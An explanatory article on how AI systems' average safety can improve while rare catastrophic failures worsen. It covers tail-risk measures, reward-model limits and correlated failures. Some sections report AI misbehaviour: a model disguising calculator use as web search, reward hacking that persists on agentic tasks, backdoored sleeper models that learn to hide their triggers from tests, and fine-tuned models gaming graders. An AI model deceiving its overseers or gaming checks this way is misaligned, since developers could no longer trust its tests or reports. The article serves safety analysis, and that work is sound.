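# Why improving average behavior can hide worsening rare catastrophic behavior in AI systems

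## What are average behavior and tail behavior in an AI system?

The average behavior of an AI system is how well it does over all its uses. Its tail behavior is how it does in the small share of cases where the outcomes are worst. Developers mostly compare systems by their averages, such as the share of questions a model gets right or the share of harmful requests it refuses. The tail matters because one bad enough outcome can outweigh a very large number of good ones.

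Average and tail behavior often improve together, but they do not have to. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that is safe nearly all the time but might, for some rare project description, suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. A score averaged over ordinary projects would be almost the same for that assistant as for a safe one.

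### Chance in the prompts and chance in the answers

Many AI systems are language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. So an unchanged model can refuse a prompt one time and give a harmful answer to the same prompt the next.

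Chance therefore affects both the prompts, because people ask for different things, and the answers, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that most safety tests cover a variety of prompts but sample only one or a few answers to each. They study the probability that a single sampled answer to one fixed prompt is harmful, also called the prompt's elicitation probability.

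Suppose two models each fail on one use in a thousand. Model A fails every time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, while Model B fails one time in a thousand on every prompt. Testing each model once on each of many random prompts would show about the same failure rate for both. But anyone who finds a prompt that makes A fail can cause the failure at will and share the prompt with others. Someone who wants B to fail has to keep trying, with about a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand tries.

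Researchers can remove randomness from a model's answers by having it always choose the most likely token. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, so each prompt had one fixed answer and only the prompts varied. They then estimated how often a model ran on far too long or got stuck repeating itself. The estimates varied substantially with the collection of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates for real use. A claim like "this model has a tail risk of one in a million" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which prompts it covers and what counts as a failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that once both are fixed, the shape of the tail is a property of the model, and training can change it.

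A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides which outputs are harmful and therefore count as failures. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would give the same or a higher failure rate for the same answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge for 20 kinds of misbehavior in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They caution that this measurement method may be imperfect.

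A judge's small errors distort estimates of tail behavior more than estimates of average behavior. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in ten thousand, and the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million. Then about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. For outright catastrophes, researchers at the Alignment Research Center admit that they do not know how to build a suitable judge, meaning one that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but that a useful model would almost never set off.

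### Four ways to summarize ten outcomes

Suppose an office gives ten tasks to an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It runs commands, edits files or sends messages, then checks the results and continues. The office records how many hours of work each task saved, using a negative number if the agent made a mess that took hours to clean up.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
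|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −16 |

The mean is the total time saved divided by the number of tasks. Here it is 20 hours over ten tasks, or 2 hours saved per task. The worst case is a loss of 16 hours. But that is only the worst of the ten tasks the office happened to try, and an eleventh could be worse. The worst case across all the tasks the agent might encounter is usually unknown.

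Finance uses two measures of tail behavior that are less extreme than the worst case. A quantile, or value at risk, is the level below which a chosen share of the worst outcomes falls. Here the 20% quantile is 3 hours, since two of the ten tasks were below that. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst chosen share. For the worst 20%, that is the average of −2 and −16, or −9 hours, so an agent that saves two hours per task on average loses an average of nine hours per task in the worst fifth of its tasks.

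The quantile marks where the tail begins, but not how far it extends. If the loss on task 10 had been 160 hours instead of 16, the 20% quantile would still be 3, while CVaR would drop from −9 to −81 and the mean from 2 to −12.4. A disaster therefore lowers the mean if it is in the sample, but a failure that occurs once in a million tasks almost never is.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines both measures for losses, so high numbers are bad. The value at risk at level β is the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability β, and CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that amount. The paper mentions 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual levels; the worst fifth of the office's tasks corresponds to a β of 80%. This definition assumes that losses vary smoothly, but the table has ten separate outcomes. *Conditional value-at-risk for general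 loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition to finite samples. In the table, this makes a difference only when the cutoff falls in the middle of a task. For example, the worst 15% includes all of task 10 and half the weight of task 9, which gives an average of about −11.3.

CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, and the share of outcomes included determines how much the ordinary cases count. Over all outcomes, it is the mean, 2. Over the worst half it is −1.4, and over the worst tenth it equals the worst case in the table.

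Most training keeps that dial at 100%. Expected-value training adjusts a model to raise its average reward, or lower its average loss, over sampled cases. By that standard, saving one more hour on each of the ten tasks counts exactly as much as cutting the loss on task 10 from 16 hours to 6. For chat models, the reward often comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. This raises average predicted approval, which is not a close measure of harm.

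### Why rare failures matter at scale

Write e for the probability that a single use ends in failure, and n for the number of uses. One use goes well with probability 1 − e. If the uses are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e)^n

and the expected number of failures is n times e. With e at one in a million:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
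|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically 100% | 1,000 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. They are confused in a footnote in Angell and colleagues, which sets the chance of at least one failure in a million queries a day equal to 1. The two values are nearly equal when n times e is far below one. At one expected failure a day, roughly 37% of days would have no failures, and some of the others would have two or three.

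The independence assumption is also doubtful. People share prompts that work, as with model A above, and failures then cluster. The expected number is still n times e, if e is the average probability over all the uses. But weeks without failures become more common than the formula implies, and the other weeks have more failures on average.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them sent only one message a week, which is surely too low, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 1,200 times a week.

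Evaluations use thousands of examples, while deployments may handle billions of queries every day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model before releasing it, and says the method is limited to behaviors that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. If each user sent one message a week, a behavior exactly that rare would occur 6,000 times a week. OpenAI also warns that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula, the run would have about a 9.5% chance of containing even one case.

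### Rarer, milder and less harmful overall

So far this section has counted every failure equally, which is enough to calculate probabilities but not harm. Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens. Exposure is how often people use a system, and how much access and freedom they give it. *Risk Decomposition*, a section of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, illustrates risk with icy roads. The risk is the probability of a crash times its severity. Grit on the road makes the ice less dangerous, while driving only when necessary reduces exposure to it.

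An agent usually poses more risk of serious failure than a chatbot because it can change things directly and, according to OpenAI, a single run can depend on hundreds of tool calls. If each of 300 calls has a one-in-a-million chance of serious failure, the whole task has about a three-in-ten-thousand chance.

Severity can also vary far more than frequency does. Williams and colleagues tracked a misbehavior called "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. They measured it at 35.2 per 100,000 messages in GPT-5.4 traffic. It is deceptive, but it probably does most users very little harm. A hypothetical failure in which an agent wipes a company's records once in a hundred million uses would be about 35,000 times rarer, but it would do more total harm if each case were more than 35,000 times as bad.

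Three claims about a new system are easy to confuse: that its failures are rarer, that they are milder, and that its total expected harm is lower. Total expected harm is the number of uses, times the probability of failure per use, times the average severity of a failure. Some invented numbers show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

| System | Uses | Failure rate | Hours lost per failure | Total hours lost |
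|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| New, with worse failures | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 3,000 |
| New, with far more use | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

Both new systems fail ten times less often per use than the old one. In one, the failures are so much worse that total harm triples. The other is used a hundred times as much, so total harm rises fivefold even though each failure is milder. That much more use presumably also brings much more benefit, so the rate per use may be the fairer measure for small harms, but the total seems to matter more for harms that nobody can undo.

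A falling failure rate is better evidence of falling harm when failures vary less in severity. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, from the same textbook, compares shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can't attack many people at once, so no few attacks account for most of the harm, and halving the number of attacks should roughly halve the total. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few enormous fires may account for most of the forest lost, and preventing many small ones might barely reduce the loss.

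*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, describes an imaginary company that faces large fire claims. The company fixes the cause of each fire and eventually eliminates 95% of the fires. Its expected losses are as bad as before because they came mostly from very rare disasters, which have different causes. The company also no longer has the medium-sized fires that used to serve as a warning.

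A lower failure rate is most of what anyone needs to know if AI failures resemble shark attacks, which usually harm one person each, but it could mean very little if they resemble forest fires, where a small share of fires causes most of the damage. When do an AI system's failures become rarer but no milder, with no drop in total expected harm?

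## How can the average improve while the worst failures become more common?

The average can improve while severe failures become more common if minor failures fall by enough to make up for the increase. Suppose a company replaces an old AI agent with a new one. Most tasks go well and cause no harm. A minor failure causes 1 unit of harm, which could stand for an hour of someone's time, and a severe failure causes 1,000 units.

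| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 2% of tasks | 0.5% of tasks |
| Severe failures | 1 per million tasks | 5 per million tasks |
| Mean cost from minor failures | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Mean cost from severe failures | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Mean cost per task | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Expected severe failures in a billion tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The average time lost per task falls by about half, even though severe failures become five times as common. Over a billion tasks, the new agent has 15 million fewer minor failures, which saves 15 million hours, and 4,000 more severe failures, which lose 4 million hours. If the estimate of 1,000 hours per severe failure is right and the company cares only about the total time lost, it should prefer the new agent.

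Suppose instead that a severe failure costs 10,000. The mean cost then rises from 0.03 to 0.055, although the agents behave as before. The two agents break even when a severe failure costs 3,750, because the four extra severe failures per million tasks then cancel the saving of 0.015 per task on minor ones. So the company has to know whether a severe failure is more than 3,750 times as bad as a minor one, and if it has never had a severe failure, it may not be able to estimate this well.

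### What hides the change

An average that correctly weights failures by severity would reveal the change, but a simple count of failures can miss it. The total failure rate falls from 2.0001% to 0.5005%, which looks like a fourfold improvement no matter how harmful the severe failures are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks rank systems by such overall rates. It proposes multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common the behavior is in real use and by how severe the harm is.

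Weighting failures by severity doesn't help if the sample contains no severe ones. In a test of 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1% for the old agent and 5% for the new one. Usually neither agent has any, and the measured weighted means are near 0.020 for the old agent and 0.005 for the new one. But a single severe failure adds 0.1 to the new agent's measured mean, making it look about five times worse than the old agent. The test therefore almost never gives a result close to the new agent's true mean of 0.010. With a million tasks for each agent, the new one would have more severe failures than the old one about 93% of the time.

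The remaining way to miss the change is to assign too small a loss to a severe failure, for example 1,000 when it is really 10,000. For the worst failures, it is hard to say what number would be high enough. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* treats its imaginary fire insurer's expected losses as infinite, which would make any average useless. Commenters replied that real losses have a ceiling, since an insurer can't owe more than the sum of its policies. That seems right for insurers, but the ceiling is less clear when a failure harms people who hold no policy.

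Switching from the mean to a tail measure may not fix this either. If a severe failure has a cost of 1,000, CVaR at the common 99% level, which is the average cost over the worst 1% of tasks, still improves from 1.10 for the old agent to 1.00 for the new one. Minor failures make up nearly all of that 1% for the old agent but only about half for the new one, with nearly all the rest being tasks that have no cost. But over the worst 0.1% of tasks, CVaR rises from about 2 to about 6.

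### How much a good average allows

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Beyond Average Safety*. They study fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model to a new job and can make it less safe. Developers often limit the average loss of safety over a set of prompts, but the proof shows that this limit guarantees little.

Let Z be the loss of safety on a random prompt, and assume for now that Z is never negative. Let μ be the highest mean loss the developer allows, τ a larger threshold above which a loss is unacceptable, and α a share of prompts between 0 and 1. The paper's Proposition 2.1 is that if ατ < μ, Z can have a mean of at most μ and still exceed τ with probability at least α.

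To prove it, let Z equal τ + η with probability α and 0 otherwise, where η is a small positive number. The mean of Z is α(τ + η). Since ατ is less than μ, we can choose η small enough to keep this mean at or below μ. Z then exceeds τ with probability α. For example, with a mean limit of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, the loss could be unacceptable on 9.9% of prompts.

It can't get much worse than that, because of Markov's inequality. For a cost Z that is never negative and any positive number a,

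P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z] / a

where E[Z] is the mean. The reason is simple: cases that cost at least a contribute at least a × P(Z ≥ a) to the mean, and the other cases can't bring it back down.

Each severe failure counts as 1,000, so the old agent, with its mean of 0.021, can have at most 21 severe failures per million tasks. The new agent's limit is 10 per million, about half as high, yet its actual rate is 5 per million, up from 1. To guarantee from the mean alone that severe failures are no more common than they were with the old agent, the company would need a mean of 0.001, which is 21 times lower than the old agent's.

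This ceiling applies only to the true mean, and only when costs can't be negative. A measured mean can be far from the true one. An agent with no minor failures would probably score exactly 0 on a test of 10,000 tasks, even if it could still fail severely. The second condition doesn't hold for changes in cost during fine-tuning, because a model can become safer on some prompts and less safe on others. If it improves by 1 on each of 999 prompts and gets worse by 999 on one, the average change is zero. Unless there is a limit on how much the model can improve on the other prompts, the average doesn't limit how much worse it can get on that one.

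The proposition shows that such a distribution exists, not that training tends to produce it. In the same paper, Entesari and Fazlyab report one small real case. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, on 5,000 examples of safe answers, then gave it 700 harmful prompts and had a classifier estimate the probability that each answer was harmful. The share of answers that scored above 0.4 fell from 43% to 35%, but the 90th percentile of the scores rose from 0.707 to 0.738. This is weak evidence, because the rise is small and has no error range, and because the classifier estimated how likely an answer was to be harmful, not how much harm it would do. In the two larger models they tried, both the share above 0.4 and the reported percentile got worse after the same kind of training.

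### Severity and exposure

Severe failures can also do more harm without becoming more common. Suppose the new agent has a severe failure once per million tasks, like the old one, but has access to more of the company's systems, so each severe failure does 10,000 units of harm. With minor failures at 0.5%, the mean harm per task is 0.015. That is lower than the old agent's 0.021, although the expected harm from severe failures has grown tenfold.

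The worst failures can become more common as the average improves, even if the model has no defect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites Anthropic's Mythos as a model whose release changed the risks simply because agents gained new capabilities.

Exposure matters because many failures do no harm if someone catches them in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

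E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation. The formula follows from assuming that decisions without harm cause no loss and that harm happens only after a failure. Multiplying the result by the number of decisions gives the total expected harm at that level of automation.

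Suppose an agent fails on 2% of tasks, and a person reviews everything it does and stops 90% of the failures, so 0.2% of tasks end in harm. A new agent fails on only 0.5% of tasks, so the reviewer stops checking. Now 0.5% of tasks end in harm, which is two and a half times the old rate, even though the new agent fails a quarter as often.

Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. That may be fair, but the failure rate can affect the level of automation, since people tend to give more freedom to a system that rarely fails. Multiplying the new, lower failure rate by the old chance that a failure causes harm will then overstate the improvement.

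There is some evidence that users do this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an Anthropic study of how often users let the agent act without approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9% of the time, up from 5%), so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

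Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 25.2% said that their attention to permissions was limited or had declined. One interviewee described approving requests without much thought when in a rush, while another had become more careful after reading horror stories about agents. These figures don't measure harm, and such habits could increase it only if giving agents more freedom causes more harm than their improved reliability prevents.

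The damage from a failure also depends on how long it runs before someone stops it. In 2012 a configuration error at the trading firm Knight Capital reactivated old code, and the firm's automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah estimate that a five-minute kill switch and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million. This assumes a 15% chance that the failure would still have led to harm, so the figure is only an illustration. A cruder estimate, which assumes the losses grew evenly, is that stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

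### A hundred copies of one agent

When companies run many copies of one model, the copies may also fail together. Suppose 100 copies each do one task a day, and each fails on 1% of days. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether or not the failures are independent.

In the middle row of the table below, half the failures have a shared cause. On 0.5% of days, something like a bad update makes all 100 copies fail. On the other days, each copy fails independently about 0.5% of the time.

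| Relation between failures | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 63% | about 1 in 13 million | practically 0 |
| Half from a shared cause | 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Always together | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Copies that always fail together have no failures on 99 days out of 100, so a manager who watched them for a month would probably see none. If the copies failed independently, the manager would see a failure on most days.

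Even if the expected number of failures is the same, clustering matters when 100 failures on one day are worse than 100 failures on separate days. A hospital that can work around one broken system may not be able to work around all of them at once. Suppose ten or more failures on the same day cause an extra loss of 10,000. The expected extra loss per day is less than 0.001 for independent copies, 50 for copies with the shared cause, and 100 for copies that always fail together. Testing one copy at a time would show a 1% failure rate in all three cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises this problem for banks, where a group of agents could exceed the bank's risk tolerance even though each agent looks acceptable alone.

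Adding more copies doesn't solve it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average of N agents' errors:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's errors, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, but ρσ² stays the same. For the 100 copies, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is about 1 if they fail independently, 7 with the shared cause, and 10 if they always fail together.

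Using different models helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents from several companies write the same missile-defense program in three programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed a short screening test on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometry mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

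The problem may also grow with capability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy. Ross and colleagues found something similar when seven models made trades in 64 scenarios, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But with only seven models, each one appears in six of the 21 pairs they compared, so the pairs are not independent.

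Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market. With accurate information, the AI traders kept prices closer to an asset's true value than random traders did. But when every AI trader received the same false commentary that the asset was worth 25–30% less than stated, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of random traders alone. If false commentary like this is rare, AI traders could make prices more accurate on average but much less accurate on the days it appears. The commentary also told the AI traders to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Real markets also have many safeguards and kinds of traders that the simulation leaves out.

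*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) raises the concern that shared mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all five reject one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes every time, all five reject one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is still 10%.

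### When the average is a good guide

The average is a good guide when the whole distribution shifts together. If the new agent had cut both minor and severe failures by a factor of four, its mean cost would have fallen from 0.021 to about 0.005, and severe failures would have fallen from 1,000 to 250 per billion tasks. A company that could measure only minor failures would still have been right to conclude that the new agent was safer. The average is also fairly reliable when failures vary little in severity, as with shark attacks, or when the sample is large enough to contain many of the worst cases.

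The mean and the tail can improve together, as they did when Ron and colleagues combined their programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote on each input. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. But the 95th percentile barely moved, from 429 to 419. Voting removes a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but not one that two of them share.

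A fall in minor failures is evidence of a fall in severe ones to the extent that they have the same causes. An agent that misreads instructions less often should send fewer emails to the wrong person, and probably delete the wrong files less often too. But if the deletions come from an unusual instruction that its training rarely or never included, they could stay just as common while everything else improves.

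## Why does training for expected reward leave rare failures in place?

Training for expected reward counts each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, so a failure that almost never happens has almost no influence on the training. In RLHF this follows directly from the objective. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, R(x, y) for the reward model's score, π for the model in training and π₀ for the model it started as. Training looks for the π that maximizes

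E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and β is the penalty per unit of KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model.

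### What a rare failure adds to the gradient

Let S(y) be an answer's reward minus its own share of the penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), and let b be the average of S. For one prompt, the gradient of the objective is

Σ π(y|x) × (S(y) − b) × ∇log π(y|x)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes y more likely. Training therefore makes above-average answers more common and below-average answers less common. But the factor π(y|x) scales each answer's contribution to the update by its probability.

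Suppose training has just begun, so there is no drift yet, and the average reward is 0.8. A catastrophic answer has a reward of −1 and a probability of one in a million, so its weight in the sum is 0.000001 × (−1 − 0.8), or −0.0000018. A mediocre answer with a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 10% has a weight of −0.02, so training pushes against it about 11,000 times as hard as against the catastrophic one.

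Fully optimizing the objective would still nearly eliminate the catastrophe. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues show that the best possible π multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds of the catastrophe relative to a typical answer would fall by a factor of e^18, or about 66 million. The failure can remain because real training stops long before that optimum and estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples.

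The formula for repeated uses applies to training samples too: a failure of probability p is absent from N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. For a training run that samples 200,000 answers:

| Probability of the failure | Expected appearances | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% |

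If a one-in-a-million failure never appears in the sampled answers, its own term in the estimated gradient is zero. If it appears once in a batch of 500 answers, its weight is 1/500, which is 2,000 times its true share. The estimate is right on average, but most runs contain no correction for the failure and a few contain a large one.

This arithmetic treats every answer separately. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so training on common cases also changes its answers in rare ones, for better or worse.

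### Catastrophes that score like poor answers

Even a failure that appears in the sample may score only slightly lower than a poor answer. Suppose the reward runs from −1 to 1, with 0.8 for a good answer, −0.8 for a poor one and −1 for a catastrophe. A change to the model turns ten poor answers per million into good ones, and one good answer per million into a catastrophe. The improved answers add 16 to the total reward and the catastrophe subtracts 1.8, so training favors the change. If a poor answer does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does a million, harm per million answers rises by 999,990 units.

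RLHF rewards usually have no formal bound, but the way reward models learn has a similar effect, because they learn from how reliably people prefer one answer to another, not from how much is at stake. In the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If people prefer a good answer to a poor one 90% of the time, the difference is ln 9, or 2.2. If they prefer the poor answer to a catastrophic one 99.9% of the time, the difference is ln 999, or 6.9, which is only about three times as large, however great the harm. People might also prefer the poor answer to an insulting one 99.9% of the time, and then the insulting and catastrophic answers would have the same reward.

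### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Unbounded rewards allow larger penalties for catastrophes, but they also allow enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true usefulness and X is the reward model's error. They ask when the drift penalty keeps training for U from going wrong.

The answer depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(at) × P(X > t) grows without limit for every positive a. There is a theorem that if the rewards of the starting model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then no matter how high the target reward or how strict the limit on drift, some model within the limit exceeds the target.

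The proof constructs such a model by moving a small share of its answers, c/t, to ones with a reward above t. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more. The drift it costs is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). With an exponential tail, that logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the cost never shrinks. With a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, and the cost goes to zero. Here is the cost of adding at least 10 to the average reward, for a power-law tail with P(U > t) = 1/t³ and an exponential one with P(U > t) = e^(−t):

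| Threshold t | Share of answers moved | Drift with the power-law tail | Drift with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the model gives its old answers 99.999% of the time and gets all its extra reward from one answer in 100,000. If V, the true usefulness, is light-tailed (extreme values are exponentially rare), its average ends up no better than the starting model's. The penalty fails in this way when the errors are heavy-tailed and true usefulness is light-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty makes the model more and more useful.

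Kwa and colleagues also describe a toy case that resembles failures becoming rarer but worse. In this case, an AI can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it games the reward, and how extreme the gaming is. They argue that training for more reward under a fixed limit on drift makes the gaming more extreme, and either makes it less frequent or makes the ordinary answers worse.

They found little sign that this happens in today's RLHF. They tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-reward text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward while adding more than 13 units of drift. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the theorem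 shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

A bounded reward would rule out this failure, but then a catastrophe couldn't score much worse than a poor answer. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its developers clip the rewards to a fixed range.

### Limits on average harm

Another option is to score harm separately and limit it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a second scorer, the cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Ideally they would require a cost of zero or less for every possible answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average instead:

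E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here C is the cost and d is an adjustable safety margin. Training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the average cost, and raises λ while the average cost is over the limit.

Under a limit of this kind, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies the limit, even though the second answer is unsafe.

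A limit on average cost can allow more catastrophic answers when the harmless ones become safer. If harmless answers have a cost of −5 and catastrophic ones a cost of 20, a limit of zero allows one answer in five to be catastrophic. If the model becomes more cautious on harmless prompts and the cost of those answers falls to −10, the same limit allows one in three. In the original case, lowering the limit to −4.9 would reduce the allowed share to 0.4%, which is far better but still 4,000 catastrophic answers per million.

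Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, a small open model. Its average cost fell from 7.51 to −6.92, well within the limit. The share of unsafe answers also fell, from 58% to 23%, but remained substantial. When they counted only positive costs, so that safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones, the unsafe share fell to 9%. However, the same cost model both guided the training and graded the answers. GPT-4, grading a different mix of prompts, rated 54% of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, compared with 31% of the other model's. These failures are all common, so the experiment shows that safe answers offset unsafe ones, but not how much this affects one-in-a-million failures.

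### Training that repairs only the common contexts

A failure can happen often in one context and still be rare overall because that context seldom comes up. If the training prompts never include that context, the failure contributes nothing to the gradient, no matter how many answers the model generates during training.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early demonstration that training can leave rare failures in place. They trained models to have a backdoor, a harmful behavior that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behavior.

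Later work found similar behavior without a deliberate backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) in production training. After RLHF, the models behaved well on chat-like tests, but their misalignment persisted on agentic tasks.

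Dubiński and colleagues then studied what happens when developers dilute bad training data with good data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and code with hidden security flaws. Trained on the insecure code alone, these models give harmful or hostile answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. After training on the mixtures, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. But when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the code examples, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code. If one prompt in a thousand had that form, GPT-4o's failures on such prompts would add only about 0.02 percentage points to its overall rate.

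In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues note that such interventions often reduce misalignment in the triggering contexts too, so they may still be worth using.

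Clean training data can even strengthen the hidden behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 970 examples per run. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of harmless tasks, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use instructions like this, called inoculation prompts, to keep bad behavior from spreading to ordinary prompts. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction.

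| Training data | Misaligned under the inoculation prompt | Misaligned under the normal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% | not stated |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

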